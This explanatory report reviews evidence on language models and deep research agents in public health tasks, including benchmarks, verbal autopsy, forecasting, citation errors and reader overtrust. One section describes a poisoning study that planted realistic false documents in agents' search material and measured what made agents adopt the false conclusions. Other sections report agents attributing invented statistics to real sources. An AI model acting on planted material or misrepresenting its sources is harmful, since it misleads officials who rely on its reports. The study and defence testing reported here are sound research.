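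The models in the table are now old, and the multiple-choice test has become fairly easy. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 19 medical tests with checkable answers. The average score on PubHealthBench was 83%, the highest of the 19, even though many of the models were small. Nobody seems to have published free-form scores for the newer commercial models.

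A newer study, *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), used software to retrieve relevant passages from the guidance and gave them to 11 open models along with each question. Ten of the 11 scored between 96% and 99.5% on multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 80% to 98%. Some scores exceeded the supposed maximum of 97%, probably because the passage shows which answer the question's writer had in mind.

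Free-form answers improved less clearly. The medium and large models usually included the key points, but even the best model kept entirely to the official passage in only 64% of its answers. An answer fails this standard even if it adds correct advice from another page of guidance, so the 64% is not comparable with o1's 74%.

Factual accuracy was harder to score. Two human reviewers agreed only moderately on which answers were accurate, and the ratings from the model used as a judge matched theirs only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

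### Reliability by disease

One might expect models to do better on diseases that people have written more about. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (March 2026) tested four older models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B) on outbreaks of four diseases in Bangladesh. Hasan classes COVID-19 and dengue as well documented, and Nipah virus and chikungunya as less documented. Each model answered 25 questions on each disease, for a total of 400 answers.

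Hasan measured how similar the models' answers were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. The average was 0.76 for both dengue and chikungunya, 0.69 for Nipah virus and 0.65 for COVID-19. Similarity fell below the level that Hasan treats as a sign of likely invention in 18 of the 25 COVID-19 questions, but not for any other disease. The amount of documentation therefore does not explain the pattern. Hasan suggests that COVID-19 did worst because advice changed quickly and the models' training text contains conflicting versions of it. That is plausible, and an agency asking about a new outbreak could face the same problem.

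Hasan also used software to compare the answers with the source passages. The software classed 33% of the answers as contradicting the passage, 6% as supported by it and the rest as neither.

The study's weaknesses are serious enough that an agency could not use its results to decide which diseases to trust a model on. Four models can agree on something false, so similarity between their answers does not establish accuracy. A fifth of the overall accuracy score comes from ratings by a model acting as judge, and Hasan discloses that these ratings were "synthetically generated" because a file was missing. Each model wrote 25 questions from a passage about a disease, and there were 25 questions per disease, so a different model may have written the questions for each disease. If so, the models may have scored worst on COVID-19 because of its questions.

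### Extracting outbreak events

Part of disease surveillance is reading news and official bulletins and recording what happened, where and when. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* reports a test of a model on this task, using the World Health Organization's outbreak reports. Two reviewers found 132 events in a sample of 20 reports. The model extracted 118, of which 94 matched the reviewers' list. It missed 29% of the reviewers' events, and 20% of the events it extracted had no match.

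The model also labeled how events were related, and it was right for 78 of 100 pairs. In most of its mistakes, it confused sequence with cause. For example, if a report described a response after an outbreak update, the model might record that the update had caused the response. This is accurate enough for a first draft of a timeline, but someone would have to correct the draft before using it to count events.

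Speed is the clearer advantage. *EpiGIS pro* describes a surveillance platform on which Claude processed 326 of 353 articles at an average of 23.5 seconds each, or about two hours in total. Claude filled in the type of disease every time, but this only measures completeness, and the entries could still be wrong.

### Assigning causes of death

Models have produced some of their best public health results in assigning causes of death from verbal autopsies. In many low-income countries, most deaths happen outside health facilities and no doctor certifies the cause. In a verbal autopsy, interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms and last days, and physicians or software then assign a cause.

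*Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared the causes of death assigned by models and physicians for 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement with the physicians, GPT-5 scored 0.71 and the two established programs, InterVA-5 and InSilicoVA, both scored 0.44. GPT-5 read the relatives' accounts, while the older programs used answers to a fixed questionnaire, so some of the improvement may come from the richer information. The researchers kept only deaths on which two physicians had agreed from the start, which removed about 40% of the original records and presumably many of the hardest cases.

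*LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 11,978 deaths from four countries for which physicians had certified the cause under strict clinical criteria. The model's first choice of cause was correct for 49% of adults, 51% of children and 54% of newborns, 5 to 10 percentage points better than older methods. Its accuracy was above 90% for maternal deaths, but it often confused heart attacks with strokes.

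The most demanding comparison is in *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studied children in six African countries whose causes of death an expert panel had determined with the help of tissue samples. GPT-4o identified 60 of 130 malaria deaths, compared with 39 for InSilicoVA and 30 for InterVA-5. A better model might not identify many more of these deaths, because malaria resembles other infections and relatives can describe only what they saw.

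The share of deaths from each cause often matters more to a health ministry than any single case. All three studies scored estimates of these shares the same way, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Study | Cause checked against | Model's score | Older programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two physicians who agreed | 0.90 (GPT-5) | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Chen and colleagues (adults) | Physicians using strict clinical criteria | 0.73 (GPT-5) | 0.71 |
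| Carshon-Marsh and colleagues | Expert panel with tissue samples | 0.36 (GPT-4o) | 0.07 and 0.08 |

The models did better than the older programs in all three studies, but by very different margins. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5's clear lead on individual deaths almost disappeared in the shares, although a statistical correction raised its score to 0.77. The rows also differ in model, country and age group, so the stricter checks do not fully explain the lower scores. Even so, a ministry that planned its malaria budget from the 0.90 figure alone would be too confident.

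### Forecasting

The best epidemic forecasting results come from models that write software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a model writes a forecasting program, tests it on past data and uses the score to write a better program. The program then calculates the forecast.

The researchers compared these programs with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a CDC project that combines many teams' weekly forecasts of hospital admissions in 52 US jurisdictions. Over a three-week test period, 14 of the system's strategies had smaller errors than the Hub's combined forecast, the usual benchmark. Two of the 14 came from a deep research tool. Such tools did poorly at distributing lead tests, but here software scored every idea against real admissions.

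The test was retrospective: the researchers ran it after the events. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) concerns a known danger of such tests. Hospitals and health departments correct their counts for weeks, so a forecast made later can use better figures than anyone had at the time. Three weeks is also a short period. Researchers have begun using similar methods to forecast in advance, which avoids the leakage.

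Models have also caught up with people at forecasting general events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. The two groups were close in the spring 2026 round, which covered questions that resolved from January to May. In the summer round, on questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records.

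Few of these questions resemble a health department's decisions. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Each had a definite answer within months. The results are good evidence that models can search for information and weigh it well, at least when the question is precise.

### Allocation from supplied data

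The most useful test for a health agency would be to give a model a complete table of local need, state the aim and score only how the model allocates resources. No study of a public health programme seems to have done this. Afane and colleagues had their tools find the data themselves. Four other studies come close in different ways.

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) had models set pandemic policy for five US states, including how much people could move around, in a simulation covering May to December 2020. Simulated infections were 25.7% lower and deaths 34.0% lower than under the states' actual policies. But the real officials had to consider schools, jobs and public consent as well as infections. The models may also have learned from their training text how the pandemic developed, which nobody knew in May 2020.

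In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), researchers worked with the country's health ministry and public health institute on choosing which health facilities to upgrade. Experts write their advice in ordinary sentences, and a model turns it into a proposed allocation. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the proposal to bring more people within reach of care, and the model revises it in response to feedback. The model is used mainly to interpret the advice, while the algorithm does the calculation.

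*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) is nearest in design, but it covers participatory budgeting, not health. In participatory budgeting, residents say which local projects they want and a city divides its budget accordingly. The researchers compared the models' allocations with those of an algorithm that maximizes total benefit, so every allocation has a clear standard to meet.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) gives models the facts about two patients and asks how strongly they recommend each one for a scarce resource. The researchers then add a clinically irrelevant detail, such as a lower-income background, and ask again. They conclude that a model's setup affects how it responds to the same facts. Choosing between two patients is much simpler than ranking 77 neighbourhoods, so supplying the data may not be enough to make a model's recommendations consistent.

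### Why the results differ

Models perform much better when they have the right data. PubHealthBench gives the clearest evidence because it tested models on the same questions with and without access to the guidance. Phi-4 14B's multiple-choice score rose from 86% to 99% when it could read the relevant passages. The verbal autopsy and epidemic forecasting systems also received their data, whereas the lead tools had to search for theirs and placed fewer than half of the target areas in their top three.

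Models also do better when their answers can be checked. When the UKHSA researchers removed the answer options, every model's score fell, by between 17 and 63 points. Checkable answers also allow a system to correct itself. Google's system could discard a forecasting program because its error score was high, but a tool writing a report on lead gets no signal that it has wrongly ranked Hunts Point–Mott Haven above Greenpoint.

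Models can make arithmetic errors even when they are given the data and there is only one correct answer. In tests by Warner and colleagues, models averaged only 44% on medical calculations without a calculator. Access to a calculator or code helped some models and made others worse. In 13 cases, Gemini 3 Pro received the correct result from a tool and then gave a different answer. Ranking districts by a formula requires similar care with numbers.

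The evidence on priorities is thinner, since no study seems to have changed only the stated aim of a public health allocation. There is still reason to expect the aim to matter, because forecasting has a single aim, to minimize error, while the lead request had no single aim. The example of Eastside and Harbour shows that correct figures alone are not enough to decide which district comes first.

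## How does a report with many sources end up wrong?

Developers call the software behind deep research mode a research agent because a model chooses each action as it goes. The agent plans the work, searches the web, reads pages, takes notes, weighs the evidence and writes the report. At each step it works mainly from text it collected or wrote earlier, so a mistake in the notes can reach the final report with a citation beside it.

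Researchers have found mistakes at each of these steps. Invented web addresses are the easiest to detect, and software can remove most of them. Errors in how an agent combines and weighs its sources are harder to find, and the remedies tested so far only reduce them.

### The steps of an agent's work

In the invented city from earlier, Harbour has the higher lead prevalence, but Eastside has more total cases. Suppose the health department asks an agent which district should get 500 more tests.

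| Step | What the agent does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the question into smaller ones | The plan covers cases in each district but omits the number of tests |
| Search | Sends queries to a search engine | A query about "vulnerable districts" returns news stories and no test results |
| Read | Opens some of the pages | The department's dashboard blocks automated access, so the agent uses an old article |
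| Take notes | Condenses what it has read | The notes keep Harbour's old rate of 35 per 1,000 but lose its date |
| Weigh | Chooses between sources that disagree | A polished report from a charity outweighs the department's own table |
| Write | Turns the notes into a report | The report fills a gap with an invented figure, or ranks districts by the age of their housing |

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, looked for such mistakes in complete records of agents' work. They first ran two models on 403 questions that required web searches. GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence on 174 of them. MiroThinker-30B, an open model, did so on only 18, but on 79 it wrote poor search queries, and on 50 it overlooked useful evidence it had already retrieved. Websites blocked automated access on about 6% of MiroThinker's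 steps.

The researchers then examined two agents that write long reports, using 100 tasks for each. The agent running GPT-5 drifted from the original request on 51 tasks and made claims that its sources did not support on 25. The agent running Step-3.5-Flash drifted on 7 tasks but made unsupported claims on 80. It ignored conflicts between sources, or relied too heavily on one source, on 23 tasks, compared with 10 for the GPT-5 agent.

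These counts are rough because a model classified the errors. Some of the errors are also minor. For example, missing a formatting instruction counts as drifting from the request. But the two agents failed in such different ways that an agency can't assume a check designed for one product will suit another.

### Where the mistakes start

Many research agents divide the work among sub-agents, each a model with its own instructions. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers write notes on them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes to particular sub-agents in Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a widely used benchmark in May 2026.

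The researchers ran each system on 20 research tasks and sampled up to 200 sentences from each kind of sub-agent. A separate model checked each sentence against the material its sub-agent had received. A sentence failed if the material did not fully support it, or if its citations were missing or incomplete. The table gives the percentage of sentences that failed.

| Job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
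|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting from or summarising one page | 3.8 | 0.9 to 6.4 | 14.9 |
| Summarising several pages together | 62.0 | – | – |
| Planning the report | 22.0 | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Mistakes were fairly rare when a sub-agent worked from one page and common when it combined several. A recommendation on lead tests depends heavily on combining pages, since no single page is likely to give the rates, the number of untested children and the insurance figures for every district. In AI-Q, more than half of the sampled sentences in the research notes made claims that the collected pages did not fully support. Such claims accounted for 79% of the mistakes in the notes, and the rest concerned citations.

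Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the sub-agent where the fault began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these faults began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researchers, even though the researchers' notes contained far more mistakes. This is partly because many notes never reach the report, and partly because the trace stops at the first sub-agent it finds that made a mistake. If the notes were wrong and the orchestrator also dropped a citation, the trace would attribute the fault only to the orchestrator.

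About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's faults concerned citations, so the facts may often have been right. TrajectoryKit, which ran a small open model at every stage, did worse, and 95% of the faults in its reports were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator repeatedly attributed precise, invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues also describe a case in which a searcher invented a claim and later sub-agents copied it into the report.

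The model that judged the sentences matched human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50, so the percentages are approximate. Commercial products may also be built differently. Since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for the early steps and a stronger one for the orchestrator, Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model strength matters more than how the sub-agents are arranged, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

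### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the web addresses that models cite exist. They used two sets of addresses. The first came from answers and reports that models wrote for 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The paper reports 53,090 addresses in this set, but the counts for the ten models analysed add up to 23,269. The second set has 168,021 addresses from three newer models' answers to experts' questions in 32 fields.

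The researchers' software requested each address and, when a page did not load, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted a dead link as a real page that had gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed. The researchers also left out pages that blocked their software, so they may have missed a few dead links.

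In the first set, 5% to 18% of each model's links were dead, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The latter share was 10.7% for the two deep research agents combined, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search.

Deep research agents had a higher average rate of invented links than ordinary search because of one product. Google's agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three-quarters of the links from deep research agents, and 13.3% of its links were probably invented. The figure for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary search, and most of its dead links led to real pages that had gone offline.

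A report with many sources gives readers many more links to check. Google's agent cited about 113 web addresses per question, about 15 of them probably invented. OpenAI's cited about 41, with one or two invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of real addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened. They could not confirm either explanation because the companies do not publish how their products work.

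Health was among the worst fields in the second set. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, Claude's figure was 4.0%. These percentages include links to real pages that have gone offline, so they don't measure how often the models invented health sources. Either way, a reader can't use a dead link to check a claim, though an archived copy may help if the page once existed.

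The researchers also tested a remedy, a short program called urlhealth that checks whether a link works. They gave it to the three newer models and let them replace bad links before finishing their answers. The table shows the percentage of dead links on the same 435 questions.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

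The "after" figures are probably somewhat too low. The paper's more detailed results class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is more than the 0.6% given as the total. The program also left 10% to 20% of each model's final links unclassified. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a browser, 11% were dead. If that share applied to all three models, roughly 2% to 5% of their final links would still be dead.

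That would still be a clear improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and a smaller one for Claude. How well the remedy works also depends on the model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

### Working links that do not support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists, so Urlhealth would pass a citation for Harbour's rate that links to the state's page on booking a test.

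Hirsch and colleagues found that the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, so its low score does not mean that most of its claims were false. Even in AI-Q's reports, about four in ten sentences that needed a citation lacked full support from the cited sources.

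The study then tested two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other instructed it not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, and the reports scored about the same for overall quality. The margin of error on each figure is about as large as the improvement, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

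A claim can also be false even when its source supports it. If a report presents Harbour's former rate as current and cites an old article that gives that rate, the citation would pass this test.

### How models weigh sources

An agent that finds several estimates of the same quantity has to weight some more heavily than others. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how six models do this in simulated workplace chats. The models were three versions of Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

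In the public health scenario, a county health officer has to advise on school closures and asks the model how common an infection is. Four sources give estimates. In one version, the health officer, the state's surveillance system and school nurses put prevalence at 8% to 9%, while an epidemiologist puts it at 2%. The researchers changed how the epidemiologist presented the estimate:

- with no details of the method
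- with a sound description of the method and a plausible correlation of 0.71 between the data sources
- with the same description and a correlation of 0.97

The last figure is not credible. Wastewater samples and clinical records are both noisy measurements, and Pradhan and Goley calculate that the correlation between them could not exceed about 0.75.

If a model treated all four sources equally, the epidemiologist would account for 25% of their total influence on its answer. With no details, the epidemiologist's share was 29% to 44%, depending on the model. It rose to 62% to 90% with the plausible correlation, and to 65% to 95% with the impossible one. All six models gave the epidemiologist more weight with the impossible correlation than with the plausible one. A higher correlation usually indicates a better method, so this result would be expected if the models used the number without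 checking whether it was possible.

When the researchers showed the models only the epidemiologist's claim and asked for a statistical review, five of the six identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. In the chat, however, the models questioned the figure in their written reasoning in just 1% to 6% of cases (GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available). Even when they did, four of the five usually went on to endorse the epidemiologist's estimate.

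The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical problems to look for. They conclude that it made no model properly selective, since models that became more sceptical of the impossible statistics also became more sceptical of sound ones. However, their figures show partial success with GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), its reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were sound, averaged over the public health scenario and two business scenarios. The checklist made Qwen worse, since it relied on the analyst more in both cases.

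The chats are simpler than real research, and the study did not test people. A busy health official might also miss the correlation of 0.97. The most important finding for an agency is that a model's success in reviewing one claim did not carry over to combining four claims.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar gap in complete research agents. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a false conclusion, had a model write realistic documents supporting it, and inserted those documents into the material available to the agents. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running three different models.

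Without the planted documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. A report counted only if it presented the conclusion as its own finding, rather than just mentioning or rebutting it. Adding more planted documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

The appearance of the documents mattered more. With three documents, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents looked like academic papers, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the papers to a little-known institution instead of a prominent one lowered the figure from 61.0% to 46.2%. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered.

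Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40% to 44% of reports when the documents entered before or during the research, and in 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Agents with research left to do could still find other evidence, but those about to write mostly used the material they already had.

The researchers had already asked the three models running these agents to check each planted document, and all three had classified every one as misleading. As in the chats, a model could recognise a bad source and still use it.

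Google's commercial agent was also vulnerable, although the researchers had to supply the documents to it directly. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when given one document and 54% when given three. When the three documents came from low-authority institutions, it did so in only 8%.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to verify important claims, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. The ranges below cover the three models.

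| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 to 76 |
| Instruction to verify | 37 to 57 |
| Second agent checks the report | 20 to 58 |
| Both | 15 to 62 |

For one of the three models, using both defences worked slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them.

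The researchers planted the documents and designed them to mislead, so the 54.7% figure is not an error rate for ordinary reports. A health agency is more likely to encounter a genuine report that is out of date. Such a report may look just as authoritative as the planted papers, and the lead study's researchers found that tools often cited old figures. If an agent responds to outdated reports as it does to planted papers, it could easily favor an old official PDF over newer counts in a plain table.

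### Report quality and factual accuracy

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, built one that scores a report's quality separately from its factual accuracy. They collected 900 reports from nine commercial agents on 100 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the quality of each report on coverage, insight, following instructions and clarity, plus one to three criteria written for the task. The instructions for writing those extra criteria exclude factual accuracy because a separate score covers it. A report can therefore score highly on quality by being thorough, well organised and easy to read, even if many of its figures are wrong.

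To measure accuracy, a second model picked out checkable statements, such as numbers, dates and events, and searched the web for evidence on each. It labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown. The accuracy score is the percentage labelled right.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) used the same method in March 2026 to score newer agents on 50 new tasks. The table gives both sets of results, with the 2025 quality scores multiplied by ten so that all scores are out of 100.

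| Agent | Quality, 2025 | Accuracy, 2025 | Version tested in 2026 | Quality, 2026 | Accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.8 | 76.2 | ChatGPT-5.4 | 76.4 | 85.5 |
| Gemini | 85.1 | 76.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| Claude | 75.3 | 60.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| Qwen | 71.7 | 72.4 | Qwen-3.5-Plus | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Doubao | 70.6 | 69.5 | Doubao | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Grok | 69.2 | 61.8 | Grok | 57.4 | 58.0 |
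| Manus | 59.5 | 82.3 | Manus-1.6-Max | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Perplexity | 68.6 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 52.5 | 76.4 | – | – | – |
| Kimi | – | – | Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 64.1 |
| MiroThinker | – | – | MiroThinker-H1 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

In 2025, the agents' quality and accuracy rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.08). Claude ranked second of nine for quality but second from last for accuracy, while Manus ranked second from last for quality and first for accuracy. The newer results show the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 and ChatGPT-5.4 have nearly the same quality score but differ by 21 points in accuracy.

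Most of the statements that lowered the accuracy scores were unverified rather than shown to be false. An average Gemini report in 2025 contained 87 checkable statements, of which 67 were right, 4 were wrong and 16 were unverified. Perplexity's reports averaged 61, with 36 right, 9 wrong and 16 unverified. An unverified statement could be a correct figure from a database the checker could not open, or it could be made up.

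The checker also makes mistakes. It agreed with human experts on 73% of a sample of 80 statements. Wang and colleagues had an expert re-examine 20 of the disagreements with help from another model, and the checker was right in 70% of them. Differences of a few points between agents therefore mean little.

Neither score would reliably reveal a wrong ranking based on correct counts, such as putting Eastside ahead of Harbour. The accuracy checker was not designed to assess recommendations, and a clear, complete account of both districts would score well on quality even if it ranked them in the wrong order.

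### Is accuracy improving?

The seven agents with scores in both 2025 and 2026 averaged about 71% accuracy in each year. Three improved and four got worse. The best score rose from 82.3% in 2025 to 85.5% in March 2026, and OpenAI's agent improved by 9 points.

The comparison is rough, because the 2026 tasks were new and may have been harder. MiroMind, which ran the 2026 tests, sells a competing agent that came first for quality and second for accuracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since March, so today's products may be more accurate than the ones tested.

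In 2025, OpenAI's reports contained an average of 46 checkable statements. At the highest accuracy score, 85.5%, six or seven of those statements would be wrong or impossible for the checker to confirm.

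## Why does a wrong report look reliable?

A reader cannot tell which six or seven statements those are without checking, and few officials have time to check all 46. They have to judge much of a report by its length, organization, precise figures, and number of sources. In experiments, longer explanations and citations made people trust a model's answers more, even when the answers were no more accurate. Experts reading about their own field seem harder to impress, but most of the evidence comes from online volunteers reading short answers.

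### Signs of care

Citations and precise figures are reasonable signs of care when a person writes the report, because they take effort. An analyst who cites 40 documents has usually had to find them, and one who writes "26 per 1,000" instead of "high" has probably looked the number up. A careless analyst could fake both, but faking takes time too, and a colleague might notice.

A sign of reliability, such as full references, is informative only if it is more common in good reports than in bad ones. Suppose 80% of careful analysts provide full references but only 20% of careless ones do. If half of all analysts are careful, a reader who sees full references can be 80% sure that the analyst was careful. But if a language model provides full references in 95% of its correct reports and 95% of its incorrect ones, the reader can't use their presence to judge whether a report is correct.

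Deep research tools are closer to the second case. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) measured 100 reports from each of four systems. Perplexity's averaged about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) and Gemini's over 9,000, so length depends heavily on which product the agency bought. These tools can also produce references easily, and Google's agent gave over 100 per question in Rao and colleagues' tests. In Chinese legal research, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found that systems giving more references tended to have less trustworthy citations, although it warns against concluding that fewer are better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a report's quality score did not predict its accuracy.

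### Longer explanations

The clearest experiment on length is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 people in the US a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Some questions were multiple choice, from high school to professional level, and others were trivia.

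For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave the answer and a level of certainty but no reasons. Participants were least confident in answers without reasons, more confident in those with short explanations, and most confident in those with long ones.

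Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

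The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and deliberately included many questions that the models found hard. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers who trust a newer model will be right more often because the model is better, not because they can judge its explanations. The longest explanations were much shorter than a deep research report, and nobody knows whether readers' confidence keeps rising over 20 pages.

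### Citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. They asked 303 online participants to type in ten questions each. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the researchers added zero, one or five citations. The citations were relevant search results for some participants and links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions for others.

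Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over none. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so participants evidently noticed some of the bad links. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points over none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

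However, participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, and checking meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations, but they did not become more suspicious of later answers.

The voting platform *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on pairs of answers from models with web search. A second platform, *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025), collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. Both teams estimated how strongly various features of an answer were associated with winning votes. In the table, zero means no association, and a negative number means that answers with more of the feature tended to lose.

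| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 |

Members of the public favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Researchers in SciArena penalised irrelevant citations, although that figure also includes citations that contradict the claim. Length and the number of citations also mattered less to researchers than to the public.

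These associations do not prove that citations caused the votes. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. The platforms also differ in design as well as in voters. SciArena removed most formatting and gave both models the same papers to work from, which limits how much appearance can affect the votes.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, taking into account how much the two answers differed in content. Researchers slightly preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources, but a larger total number of citations, by a typical margin, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. *OmniScientist* (2025), however, reports that in its own evaluation of literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently did better even if they barely discussed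 the references. Even experts may therefore favour an answer because it has more citations.

There is less direct evidence on precise numbers, since Pradhan and Goley's test with an impossible correlation involved models, not people.

### Ease of reading

People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to read, partly because they mistake that ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that the content is familiar or sound. Language models write smoothly about almost anything, even when they are wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that users may therefore mistake polished language for reliability and skip checking when it matters most.

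*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) fits this explanation. The researchers took 150 questions from an online health forum where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a mixture of answers without knowing their source.

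| | Doctors' answers | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Judged valid (%) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants found the model's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. They trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors', with no statistically significant difference. Some of the doctors' answers printed in the paper contain typing errors and broken sentences, which may have lowered their ratings. But scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers did not vary fluency separately from content, so we cannot conclude from this study that fluency caused the ratings.

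The result is also less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An answer could count as low accuracy if one of the four physicians said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors' answers used for comparison were ordinary forum replies, not selected for accuracy, and some may have been poor.

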